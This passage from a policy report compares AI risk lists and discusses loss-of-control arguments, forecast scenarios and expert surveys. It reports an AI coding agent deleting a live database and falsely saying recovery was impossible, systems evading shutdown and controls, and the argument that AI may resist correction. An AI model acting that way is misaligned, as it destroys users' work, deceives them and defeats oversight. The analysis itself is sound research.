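Several official or semi-official lists have more influence on policy than the MIT repository. The *International AI Safety Report* and the World Internet Conference report each use their own categories. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. NIST's 2024 generative AI profile, a companion to its broader guidance on managing risk, lists more than 200 suggested actions.

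China's list is the newest. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) in September. The framework is not mandatory, but regulators may use it as a guide when they oversee AI products, according to a Chinese law professor interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026).

| List | Basis for sorting | Categories |
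|---|---|---|
| MIT repository (Slattery and colleagues) | Type of harm, with cause as a separate scheme | Seven domains, 24 subdomains |
| Safety Report (Bengio and colleagues) | Mainly the source of the risk | Malicious use; malfunctions; systemic risks |
| World Internet Conference (Qiao and colleagues) | Main impact | Misuse and crime; information integrity; critical systems; social cognition and structure; catastrophic and existential |
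| EU code of practice | Duties of companies with the most capable models | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; any further systemic risks the company identifies |
| NIST generative AI profile | None: 12 risks in alphabetical order | Weapons information; confabulation; dangerous or hateful content; privacy; environment; bias; human-AI configuration; information integrity; information security; intellectual property; obscene or abusive content; value chain |
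| China's Framework 3.0 (TC260) | Where the risk arises | Inherent in the technology; in its application; derivative effects on society and the environment |

### One deleted database

In July 2025 an AI agent on Replit, an online coding platform, deleted a company's live database after the user asked it to pause code changes. According to press reports at the time, the agent also told the user, wrongly, that the data could not be restored. Qiao and colleagues report that Replit responded by separating the databases developers experiment on from the live ones.

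In the MIT repository, the Replit case could fit three subdomains, but coders must choose the most relevant one. It could go under lack of robustness, because the agent failed at its job; under AI pursuing its own goals, which covers systems that act against what users want; or under overreliance, because somebody trusted the agent with live data. The causal scheme is less ambiguous, since an AI system caused the harm unintentionally and after deployment. But a coder who blamed Replit for giving the agent access to live data would record a human cause.

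The case clearly fits under malfunctions, in Bengio and colleagues' section on reliability. It would not count as loss of control, because the user could still stop the agent.

Qiao and colleagues tell the story in their opening chapter, before they introduce their five categories, and do not assign it to one. The closest category is critical systems, which includes operational failures of embedded AI. But they define it by harm to infrastructure, public services and important decisions, so it would easily cover a hospital's patient records but might not cover a small software company's customer list.

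China's framework has two categories that could cover the Replit case. Under application risks, TC260 lists agents that carry out sensitive operations because they have excessive permissions, and agents that misread the user's intent. Under inherent risks, it lists models that break rules or refuse instructions in order to finish a task. These categories are probably the most useful for an engineer because each suggests a different repair. Replit could fix the permissions itself, but only the model's developer could retrain the model.

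NIST wrote its profile when most systems produced text and images, and none of its 12 risks is about an agent taking a wrong action, so the deletion itself doesn't clearly fit any of them. The false statement about recovery would count as confabulation, NIST's word for confident errors. The user's trust in the agent would come under human-AI configuration, which includes overreliance.

The case would almost certainly not count under the EU code, because the AI Act reserves the term "systemic risk" for harms that can spread at scale, and a single company's lost data is too small. If the same fault wiped thousands of databases in a week, the company behind the model would find it much harder to argue that the harm fell outside the code.

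A statistician using these lists to count incidents could therefore record the same event as a malfunction, a permissions problem or a case of overreliance, or leave it out, depending on the list.

### Where the lists agree and where they split

All six lists include cyberattacks. Five of the current lists clearly cover help with chemical or biological weapons, as did the 2025 edition of China's framework. Very different institutions therefore agree that these risks exist, but not on how large they are.

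Loss of control appears in every list except NIST's. NIST restricted its profile to risks that already had an empirical evidence base in 2024 and set aside more speculative risks from future systems, so we can't infer from the omission how serious NIST thought loss of control might be. Legislators have since taken up the risk in California's Senate Bill 53 and a US Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025).

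The five lists that include loss of control put it in different places. Bengio and colleagues treat it as a malfunction, which suggests a fault that engineers could repair. Qiao and colleagues put it with catastrophic risks, next to self-replication and the spread of dangerous capabilities. TC260 puts escape from human control at the end of its derivative risks, but classes models that refuse to shut down as an inherent risk. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, which covers an earlier version of TC260's framework, gives job losses, data centres' electricity use and students' declining creativity as other derivative risks. A ministry that assigned one team to each category could therefore have loss-of-control experts and energy economists on the same team.

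The lists split differently on jobs. The MIT repository, the Safety Report and the World Internet Conference report all include risks to jobs, but NIST's 12 risks and the EU code's four named risks do not. The NIST and EU documents are mainly for organisations managing their own models or products, and no single company can manage the labour market.

China's TC260 framework lists the risk that certain countries will use technological monopolies and export controls to cut off supplies of chips, software and tools. The other lists have no real equivalent. NIST's "value chain" risk sounds similar but concerns faulty or untraceable components from outside suppliers. American officials defend their controls on advanced chips as a security measure, so they would be unlikely to accept such controls as an AI risk.

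Some apparent disagreements between the lists are only differences in vocabulary. NIST's "confabulation" is largely what TC260 calls "hallucination", and many examples would fall under false or misleading information in the MIT repository. Slattery and colleagues compare this to the "jingle-jangle fallacies" of psychology, in which researchers use one name for different things or different names for the same thing. A table of equivalent terms can fix most cases of different names for the same thing. Bagehorn and colleagues have released open-source tools that link risk definitions to tests, datasets and safeguards.

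### Two meanings of "systemic risk"

One name for two things is harder to notice, because everyone appears to agree. "Systemic risk" is the best example.

The systemic risks in Bengio and colleagues (2026) are effects on the labour market and risks to human autonomy, such as growing dependence on AI for decisions. Both can occur without any particular model failing.

The AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must also be able to spread at scale and have a significant effect on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

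The EU code and the Safety Report use "systemic risk" to mean largely different things. The Safety Report puts cyberattacks, biological weapons and manipulation under malicious use, and loss of control under malfunctions. Its two systemic risks are therefore different from the four that the EU code names.

The Safety Report and the AI Act use "systemic risk" to mean different things. Two officials could therefore truthfully announce that they will each spend ten million euros on "reducing systemic risk from AI" without agreeing on which risks to reduce. The official using the Safety Report might fund retraining and research on how AI affects independent judgement, while the one using the AI Act might fund tests of whether models help people make pathogens.

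The gap is narrower in the Act than in the code's four named risks. The Act's phrase "society as a whole" could include mass unemployment if it came from a model's capabilities, and the code also lists further dangers for companies to consider, such as those to economic security and democratic processes. But a company must always test for the four named risks, whereas it decides for itself whether any of the others applies.

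Bank regulators use "systemic" in a third sense, for the failure of one institution or supplier that brings down others. Qiao and colleagues use it this way when they describe banks that depend on the same few AI suppliers. An outage at one of these suppliers could be systemic in this sense without involving any dangerous capability or long-term change in society. Negotiators could avoid the ambiguity by naming the harm, such as lost jobs, pathogens or simultaneous bank failures.

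### What the lists leave out

Like the UN panel, Qiao and colleagues leave out military AI. They acknowledge that military uses carry a range of risks and are important to AI safety governance, but say their research focuses elsewhere. The AI Act exempts systems made exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The MIT repository is the most explicit of the six lists about weapons that select their own targets, which it groups with cyberattacks and biological weapons. Governments discuss autonomous weapons in separate UN talks in Geneva.

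As a result, someone who reads only the main assessments could conclude that terrorists and criminals cause the worst outcomes from AI weapons. The same model may help both a criminal group and an army find weaknesses in software, but these reports examine only the criminal use.

The Safety Report has also narrowed its scope. Its 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, environmental impacts and copyright, which the 2026 edition does not treat as separate risks. Bengio and colleagues made the change after a consultation, to concentrate on "emerging risks", meaning those at the frontier of AI capabilities. They argue that careful analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and that a narrower report would complement the UN panel's work.

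This is a reasonable way to divide the work, but a minister who compared the two editions without reading the explanation might think that biased decisions and leaks of personal data had become less serious. These problems already affect people, and often involve systems far less advanced than frontier models. The arrangement also depends on the UN panel covering these problems in as much depth, and the panel's first full report is not due until 2027.

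NIST's profile has an entry for each of the four subjects that the Safety Report dropped. The MIT repository has separate subdomains for bias, privacy and environmental harm, but none for copyright. Disputes over AI companies copying artists' work would most likely go under its subdomain on the devaluation of human effort.

### What laws and standards cover

Since 2025, researchers at MIT and Georgetown University have used the 24 subdomains to find out which risks AI governance documents address. The documents come from AGORA, an archive of laws, regulations, standards and similar texts about AI kept by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* covers more than 1,000 documents from a snapshot of the archive taken on 23 March 2026.

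A language model gives each document a score from one to three for every subdomain. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026), which uses the results, explains that a score of one means the document does not mention the risk. Good coverage requires clear, specific references and at least several sentences of description.

According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the subdomains at the two extremes are:

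| Covered by the most documents | Covered by the fewest documents |
|---|---|
| Security weaknesses and attacks | AI welfare and rights |
| Governance failure | Multi-agent risks |
| Lack of capability or robustness | Economic and cultural devaluation |
| Loss of privacy | Concentration of power |
| Lack of transparency | Environmental harm |

Governance failure probably does not belong near the top. Almost any AI law discusses oversight, and the language model tends to count any mention of governance as coverage of this risk. The MIT AI Risk Initiative warned on an earlier version of the map that the model handled this subdomain too poorly to support the finding.

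The other results are more plausible but still rough. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* describes how the researchers compared five language models with six human reviewers on just six documents before the first mapping of about 950. A systematic validation study is still under way. Most of the documents are US federal documents in English, and many are proposals that never became law, so the map mainly shows what people in Washington write about AI.

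*Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (Franklin, 2026) scored 21 governance instruments against 29 types of risk, from zero if the instrument did not address the risk to three if it had both rules and means of enforcing them. The average score was 0.64. Economic risks were again almost entirely unaddressed, as were societal risks. The scores are one person's judgements, but they take account of enforcement, which the MIT map does not. A document can get full marks for covering privacy without giving anyone the power to punish a leak.

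Three of the five least-covered subdomains belong to domain 6, socioeconomic and environmental harm, although over 75% of the frameworks in the repository mention some part of this domain. Multi-agent risks and AI welfare are rare in both the frameworks and the governance documents.

Other laws may still cover a risk that AI documents neglect. AGORA includes only documents that deal directly and substantively with AI. An emissions limit for power stations applies to the electricity a data centre uses, and competition law applies to AI companies, even if neither mentions AI. Governments have long experience with pollution and monopolies, so they may need fewer new rules for these risks. They have much less experience and law to draw on when AI agents collude.

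### Why counting mentions does not measure importance

The number of entries a risk has in the MIT AI Risk Repository is a poor measure of its importance, because it depends on how finely each framework divides the subject. A framework that splits bias into ten kinds can give it ten entries. According to the repository's *Repository Update* (2025), nine frameworks added in April 2025 brought about 600 entries, or about 67 each, while nine more added in December brought about 200, or about 22 each. The April frameworks had more entries because they divided the subject more finely, not because they had found three times as much danger.

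Having a separate category in a list of AI risks doesn't show how large a risk is. Medical classifications are similar. The American version of the International Classification of Diseases has separate codes for people bitten by a dolphin and people struck by one. These codes help hospitals keep accurate records, but they don't measure the threat from dolphins.

Counting the frameworks that mention a risk, rather than the entries, keeps a framework from counting more than once when it splits that risk into several entries, but it doesn't correct for copying. The repository includes Weidinger's taxonomy and several closely related ones, and people who write new lists read the old ones. If ten lists mention a risk because one influential paper did, they are closer to one independent opinion than to ten.

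New risks, by contrast, may be underrepresented in the repository. Hardly anyone wrote about groups of AI agents when few agents existed, so multi-agent risks would be rare there even if they turned out to be very serious.

Slattery and colleagues do not claim to measure importance, since the repository records neither likelihood nor severity. Expert rankings of the 24 subdomains come closer, though they measure what experts believe rather than how much harm occurs. Similarly, 42% of the repository's entries name an AI system as the cause, but this does not mean that AI systems will cause 42% of the harm, because a single entry might stand for a million small scams or for one pandemic.

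## Near-term and long-term risks: arguments and scenarios

None of the six lists sorts risks by when the harm is likely to come. People do this informally when they call biased hiring software a "near-term" risk and an AI takeover a "long-term" one. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) found that writers use these labels to mean several different things, sometimes within one definition. For example, a 2017 careers guide by Miles Brundage defined near-term issues by date, as those society is "grappling with today", but long-term issues by technology, as those that arise mainly once AI is much more advanced.

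### Four questions about time

Prunkl and Whittlestone separate four scales: how advanced the AI is, how far off its effects are, how certain they are and how extreme. Extremity has little to do with time. But a government also has to decide when to act, and the answer may be years before the harm arrives. Two risks show how these questions about time can come apart:

| | Junior lawyers let chatbots do their drafting and never learn to spot a bad contract | AI agents break into well-defended hospitals without human help |
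|---|---|---|
| How capable must the AI be? | Today's chatbots are enough | Probably more capable than today's agents |
| When does the harm come? | Around 2045, when these lawyers are in charge | Perhaps within a year or two |
| How certain is it? | Speculative | Fairly well understood, since criminals already hold hospitals to ransom |
| When must action start? | While the lawyers are still training | Now, because hospitals replace old software slowly |

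Qiao and colleagues cite OpenAI's July 2026 finding that models could not yet carry out a whole attack on a well-defended target alone. The hospital attack is therefore the long-term risk if "long-term" means that the technology is not yet capable enough, but the scenario involving the lawyers is the long-term risk if it refers to when the harm occurs. "Time horizon" is clearest when it means only the period over which people expect the harm.

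People who mix up these questions can end up arguing about different things. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni criticised the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI by citing a survey in which experts did not expect such systems soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on such systems arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the real disagreement was about whether work on the problem was important and feasible at the time. They also warn that using only the labels "near-term" and "long-term" leads researchers to neglect what falls between them, such as effects five to ten years away.

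### The dispute over attention

The labels have also come to stand for two camps that compete for attention and money. "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a 2023 editorial in *Nature*, argued that talk of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies because it attracts investment and weakens the case for regulating them. On this view, when ministers spend time on human extinction, they have less time for present harms such as wrongful arrests.

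*Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) applies a principle from risk management to AI, that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Emergency departments examine many people with chest pain who turn out to be well, because sending home one person with a heart attack is a much worse mistake. Price suggests commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in ten million flights as a very rough upper limit on the acceptable risk of human extinction from AI.

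The rule is a good reason to investigate a risk, but it doesn't show how much to spend on it. The aviation figure is hard to apply because it isn't clear what would correspond to a flight. If each release of a new model counts as a flight, and companies release 1,000 models, the total risk is about one in 10,000.

Critics of such rules point out that anyone could demand action by describing a big enough disaster, however improbable. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. Price answers that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny, so the case for acting depends on how good those estimates are.

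Some people who work on advanced AI make the opposite complaint, that present harms crowd out preparation for a catastrophe that would be far worse. Scams get more attention than a disaster that has not happened because they make the news every week and already have victims who can lobby ministers.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of catastrophe distracts the public. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five news headlines about existential risks (threats to humanity's survival), each with a short opening text. Others read about immediate risks or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep differences in writing style from affecting the results,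 they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*.

The headlines about existential risks made people slightly more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe, raising ratings by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. Concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall. Ratings of AI's ability to cause those harms rose by 0.18 points in February and 0.12 in June, though the June rise was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

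One result did suggest distraction. In the May experiment, people who had read about existential risks rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After the same correction, this difference was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and it did not appear in the larger June experiment.

Participants also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. But the question covered the next ten years, so someone who expected a catastrophe in 2045 would have rated it unlikely.

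The experiments are good evidence that a few headlines do not distract the public from present harms. However, the dispute is mostly about ministers, funders and editors, who have limited time, money and space. A participant can give two risks the same high rating, but a funder who spends money on one has less for the other. Hoes and Gilardi also did not test the effect of years of news coverage, or whether attention to present harms crowds out preparation for long-term risks.

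Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public engagement. They tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern rises when messages are about nearer harms, such as lost jobs or damage to relationships and mental health. If they are right, even campaigners who mainly fear a catastrophe have a practical reason to talk about present harms.

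### Proposals for common ground

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) tried to bring the near-term and long-term camps together. Price takes up their point that technology can show "strong path dependence", meaning that decisions made now may limit later choices. For instance, a country that sets up an office to investigate AI scams will already have trained investigators and legal powers when a more dangerous system fails, while one that lets companies keep incidents secret may struggle to change that rule in an emergency.

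Stix and Maas responded to this dispute by proposing that the two camps agree on measures even if their reasons differ. Both could support independent testing of AI models, for example.

In *Two types of AI existential risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh questions whether present harm and catastrophe are separate subjects. The paper distinguishes a decisive catastrophe, a sudden event such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, from an accumulative one, in which smaller harms weaken society until it can no longer survive a shock it would once have withstood. For example, disinformation might erode trust in government while cyberattacks weaken banks and power grids, and a later crisis might then cause a collapse.

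Kasirzadeh's distinction gives people who fear catastrophe a reason to care about harms such as scams. But the accumulative version is hard to test, because almost any social problem could count as a step towards collapse unless somebody specifies which harms reinforce one another and what measurements would show that happening.

### The argument for loss of control

The best-known route to a decisive catastrophe is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. The argument has many versions, but most need something like these five premises:

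1. Companies will build AI systems that outperform people at most of the skills that bring power, such as planning, persuasion, hacking and research.
2. Companies and governments will let these systems pursue goals with little supervision, because supervision is slow and expensive.
3. Developers will not have a reliable way to make a system's goals match what they intended.
4. A system with the wrong goals will often resist correction and gather resources, because both are useful for almost any goal.
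5. People will not notice and stop it in time.

If all five are true, people will lose control of some powerful AI systems.

The fourth premise comes from instrumental convergence, an idea Bostrom set out in a 2012 paper. A system with the goal of maximising a company's sales cannot do so if someone switches it off, so staying on is useful to it even if nobody designed it to protect itself. The argument does not assume that the system is malicious or conscious.

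The argument depends on all five premises, so moderate doubts about each one compound. Suppose someone gives each premise an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are. The chance that all five are true is about 33% (0.8⁵). At 95% each it would be 77%, and at 50% each it would be 3%. These numbers are invented, but they show how two reasonable people could reach very different estimates. They also cover only one of the ways people might lose control.

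Some evidence supports the third and fourth premises. The United Nations panel, which found reliable control methods lacking, also reports that AI systems in laboratories have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Qiao and colleagues cite an incident in which an OpenAI model got around its controls during a test and affected real infrastructure. Acting against instructions in these ways is still far from gaining lasting power.

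### Objections to the argument

In 2015 the computer scientist Andrew Ng compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, arguing that nobody could work productively on either problem. His argument was more persuasive before capable AI agents existed. Researchers can now examine agents that break their instructions, and test ways to prevent it.

In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi object to the idea's origins. They trace today's debate to 1990s science fiction, especially Vernor Vinge's writing about a "Singularity", and call it a scandal that this dream still shapes the discussion. These origins may help explain the idea's appeal, but they do not show that any of the premises is false.

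A more direct objection is that instrumental convergence describes a machine that pursues one goal regardless of the consequences. Language models learn from human writing and feedback, and developers can reward them for accepting correction, so they may have no fixed goal that would give them a reason to resist being switched off. Defenders reply that companies also train agents to finish long tasks despite obstacles, and that a system that behaves well under supervision may not behave well without it. Tests can provide some evidence, but the argument is about much more capable systems, which nobody can test yet.

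Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that greater intelligence would quickly bring power. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but remained tools. They reject treating AI like a separate species.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give the latest version of this view. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research, but they expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit its effects on society. For example, if AI designs new drugs faster, clinical trials will still take years unless governments find ways to speed them up.

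Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. They want a broad set of safety defences, of which alignment (making a system's goals match what people intend) is only one. They consider society's resilience the most neglected of these defences.

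Slow institutions are a good reason to doubt that AI will transform medicine in two years, but they offer less protection against loss of control, because an AI system that breaks into computers does not need a regulator's permission. It would still need people, money and machinery to hold power in the physical world, which might give its opponents time to respond. Resilience is worth paying for whoever is right about these risks, since a hospital that can run without its computers is also safer from cyberattacks by human criminals.

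### Four paths to 2030

How soon loss of control could become possible depends on how fast AI improves, which nobody can predict reliably. Governments therefore use scenarios, which describe several plausible futures. The UK's Government Office for Science stresses in *AI Scenarios 2030* that its scenarios are tools for testing policy and "not predictions". Officials ask how a plan would work in each future. For example, a four-year programme to train model testers might work well if progress stalled. If progress accelerated, the systems they had trained to test would be obsolete before they started work, so a shorter course for fewer people might be better.

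In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) developed four scenarios for the OECD. They reviewed research, interviewed nine specialists and extrapolated past trends, using information available up to October 2025. They did not assign probabilities to the scenarios.

The trends concern task length, meaning how long a task takes a skilled person. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gives AI agents more than a hundred software tasks and estimates the task length at which an agent would succeed half the time. METR calls this length a "time horizon" in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, but the term does not refer to when a harm will occur.

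| Scenario | Assumption about task length | Software task length in mid-2030 | AI in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Levels off at twice the 2025 figure | 4 hours | Needs detailed prompts and checking | Airliner speeds after 1960 |
| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer | 2 days | Useful assistant for well-defined tasks | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
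| Progress continues | Keeps doubling at the 2025 rate | 24 days | Completes long professional projects on a computer | Computer chips under Moore's law |
| Progress accelerates | Each doubling is 10% faster | More than a month | Matches or surpasses people at most or all mental tasks | Cost of DNA sequencing |

A "day" in these figures appears to mean 24 hours of work. Task length was about two hours in late 2025 and had been doubling every seven months, which gives roughly 560 hours by mid-2030. That is about 24 days of 24 hours, or 70 eight-hour working days. "Progress continues" would therefore mean projects that take a person about 14 working weeks.

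The specialists mostly expected something between "progress slows" and "progress continues", but considered a wide range of outcomes plausible. In 2026, AI has improved at software tasks faster than any of the four paths implied. Doubling every seven months would have brought task length to about seven hours by November 2026, and the accelerating path would have brought it to eight or nine. Qiao and colleagues report that METR warns that estimates beyond 16 hours are highly uncertain, which suggests that the best models have reached the limit of what METR's tasks can measure well. The United Nations panel cites a study in which task length doubled every four to seven months, and a four-month doubling time would give 19 hours.

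"Progress stalls" is therefore already wrong about software, since it allowed for only four hours by 2030. Events so far favour "progress continues" or "progress accelerates" for work that is easy to check. But "progress accelerates" also requires AI to match people at most or all mental work, and the rejected research papers suggest that it does not yet do so. Hobbs and colleagues also point out that AI might advance rapidly until 2027 and then plateau.

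A plateau in AI progress would not necessarily mean less harm. In one GO-Science scenario, progress slows but AI still causes significant disruption. People can keep finding new uses, including criminal ones, for existing systems.

### Sorting risks by urgency and consequence

Qiao and colleagues set priorities without dividing risks into near-term and long-term. They judge urgency by how much harm is already occurring, how fast it spreads and how long people have to intervene. They judge potential consequences by how far the harm might reach, how long it might last and whether people could reverse it. Each combination calls for a different response. The grid below includes three risks as examples:

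| | Limited consequences | Widespread or lasting consequences |
|---|---|---|
| **More urgent** | Rapid response: deepfake scams | Safeguards before release: loss of control |
| **Less urgent** | Routine management and review | Long-term monitoring: lawyers' lost skills |

Qiao and colleagues set no numerical thresholds, so placing a risk takes judgement. Deepfake scams are common and easy to copy, but each one usually harms only a few people. Banks and online platforms can limit the damage by sharing reports quickly and warning customers. A loss of skills among lawyers could eventually affect a whole legal system, but it would build up slowly, and law firms could change their training if monitoring showed a decline.

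Loss of control is an urgent risk even though it has not happened, because people might have very little time to intervene once a system had escaped. Developers therefore need to test for dangerous capabilities before release and make sure they can shut the system down. Qiao and colleagues call for particular caution about advances that could lead to superintelligence until developers have established that such systems are safe and controllable.

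Someone who thought such systems were 50 years away would move loss of control down to long-term monitoring. People would then be debating how much time is left to act, which is easier to discuss than whether "long-term" risks matter. Qiao and colleagues expect risks to change position on the grid as capabilities spread and safeguards improve, so they recommend regular reassessment.

The grid does not include probability. A catastrophe with a one-in-ten chance could be in the same box as one with a one-in-a-billion chance, although few governments would spend the same amount on preventing them.

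## What surveys of experts and forecasters show

Past cases can't be used to calculate the probability of an unprecedented harm, so researchers ask specialists and skilled forecasters for their best guesses. Their estimates for an AI catastrophe by the end of 2030 range from 0.01% to more than 20%, and much of that spread arises because surveys define catastrophe differently.

### A Delphi study of 24 risks

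*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Delphi study, a survey in rounds in which anonymous experts see each other's answers and reasons and may revise their own. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and each had at least two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions. They first rated the 24 risk subdomains of the MIT repository in September 2025 and could change their ratings in October and November. Of these experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

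For each risk, an expert spread 100 points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely each level was over the next five years. An expert who put 20 points on "catastrophic" was giving it a 20% chance. The researchers described every level for ten kinds of harm. Here are three of those kinds, for the top three levels:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democracy |
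|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments carry on as they are and add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

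On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by late 2030 under business as usual. These five had the highest average severity on a scale from one to five:

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe (95% interval) | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
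| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | Between 5% and 10% |

"Competitive dynamics" means a race in which companies or states release unsafe systems. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who deliberately use AI to do harm. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities, such as deception or weapons design, that could cause mass harm through misuse, accident or an AI system's own goals. Saeri and colleagues accept that an AI system that helped make a bioweapon could belong in both of the last two categories.

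With pragmatic mitigations, five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm (12%), power centralisation, and inequality and unemployment (11%). None of the 24 risks fell below 5%.

The intervals show roughly how much the average might have differed if the researchers had recruited different but similar experts, not how likely the experts are to be right. The order of the top five means very little, since only 0.05 points separate first from fifth. The count of 18 is also uncertain, because the interval for false information extends below 10% and other risks near that threshold could cross it too.

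Saeri and colleagues did not ask about the combined chance of a catastrophe, and they warn against inferring it from the figures for individual risks. Eighteen independent risks with a 10% chance each would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe, but these risks are not independent, and one event could count under several of them.

The researchers also tested numerically for consensus on how vulnerable various groups are to each risk and how responsible each group is for dealing with it, but not on severity. They counted experts as having reached consensus if at least 90% of ratings were within one point of the median on a five-point scale and more than 60% were equal to the median. (The supplement gives the second figure as 50%.) Experts agreed most often that AI users and the general public are highly vulnerable, and that governments and the developers of general-purpose AI are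 highly responsible.

The experts reached consensus in 81% of cases where the median rating was "extremely vulnerable", compared with 14% where it was "moderately vulnerable". Part of this difference may be arithmetic. Unlike a median of three, a median of five, the top of the scale, guarantees that at least half the experts chose the same rating, which almost meets the second condition for consensus.

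The finding that 18 risks exceed 10% is therefore based on an average of the experts' opinions, not a consensus. On severity, the experts disagreed most sharply about the chance of a catastrophe.

### A million deaths or 100 billion dollars

Hurricane Ian did more than $110 billion of damage in 2022 and killed about 150 people. An AI failure on that scale would count as "catastrophic" in this study because of the financial damage. An AI-assisted attack that killed 900,000 people would count only as "severe" based on its death toll.

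One expert pointed out that it would also count as a catastrophe if a million software engineers each lost a year's pay of $100,000, and that this could happen in a future that was going well for people in general.

Some experts added up losses over the five years, so $20 billion a year was enough to reach the $100 billion threshold. One of them thought AI-assisted financial scams had already passed that rate. The FBI reported nearly $21 billion in losses from all cyber-enabled crime in 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Five more years at that level would come to about $105 billion, and whether this counted as an AI catastrophe would depend on how much of the crime was attributed to AI.

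A million deaths is a far harder threshold to reach. Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters, counted four natural pandemics of that size in the past century, which implies about an 18% chance of one in any five years. If the Delphi experts had been thinking only of deaths, their 21.5% would mean that dangerous AI capabilities were slightly more likely than a natural pandemic to kill a million people by 2030. Some of them may believe that, but more probably many were thinking of financial losses or harm to democracy. The ratings don't show which kind of harm the experts had in mind.

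Saeri and colleagues argue that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable under many risk management frameworks. The argument is strong if the catastrophe is a million deaths, but weaker if it is a loss of $100 billion, which rich countries have absorbed from a single storm.

Comparisons between risks are less reliable because experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so 163 people could judge lack of transparency and 34 could judge environmental harm. Someone who has studied a danger for years should understand it better than an outsider, but may also have chosen the subject because it already seemed alarming. One risk could therefore score higher than another because its specialists worry more.

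In one question, all 272 experts chose the three risks that concerned them most from the full list of 24. Their choices varied widely, and even the most popular, weapons and cyberattacks, got votes from only 26.8% of them. Each risk would have received votes from 12.5% if they had chosen at random. Weapons and cyberattacks was followed by power centralisation (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and dangerous capabilities and loss of a shared reality (21.6% each). Overreliance on AI ranked eighth on this question but 20th for severity, perhaps because experts who don't specialise in it see it every day.

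Saeri and colleagues kept both scenarios to a sentence to avoid anchoring people on numbers such as a share of national income. They accept that experts may have pictured different policies, and the comments show that some did. For one expert, pragmatic mitigations included mandatory tests before release and controls on computing power. Another had in mind labels showing where content came from and the removal of harmful posts. The drop from 21.5% to 12% for dangerous capabilities therefore reflects general optimism about doing something, and governments can't use it to choose which policy to adopt.

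Another expert asked whether to count all the harm or only the harm AI adds compared with a world without it. For environmental harm, the two totals could differ greatly, since the climate would be warming anyway.

### Why another survey's figures are far lower

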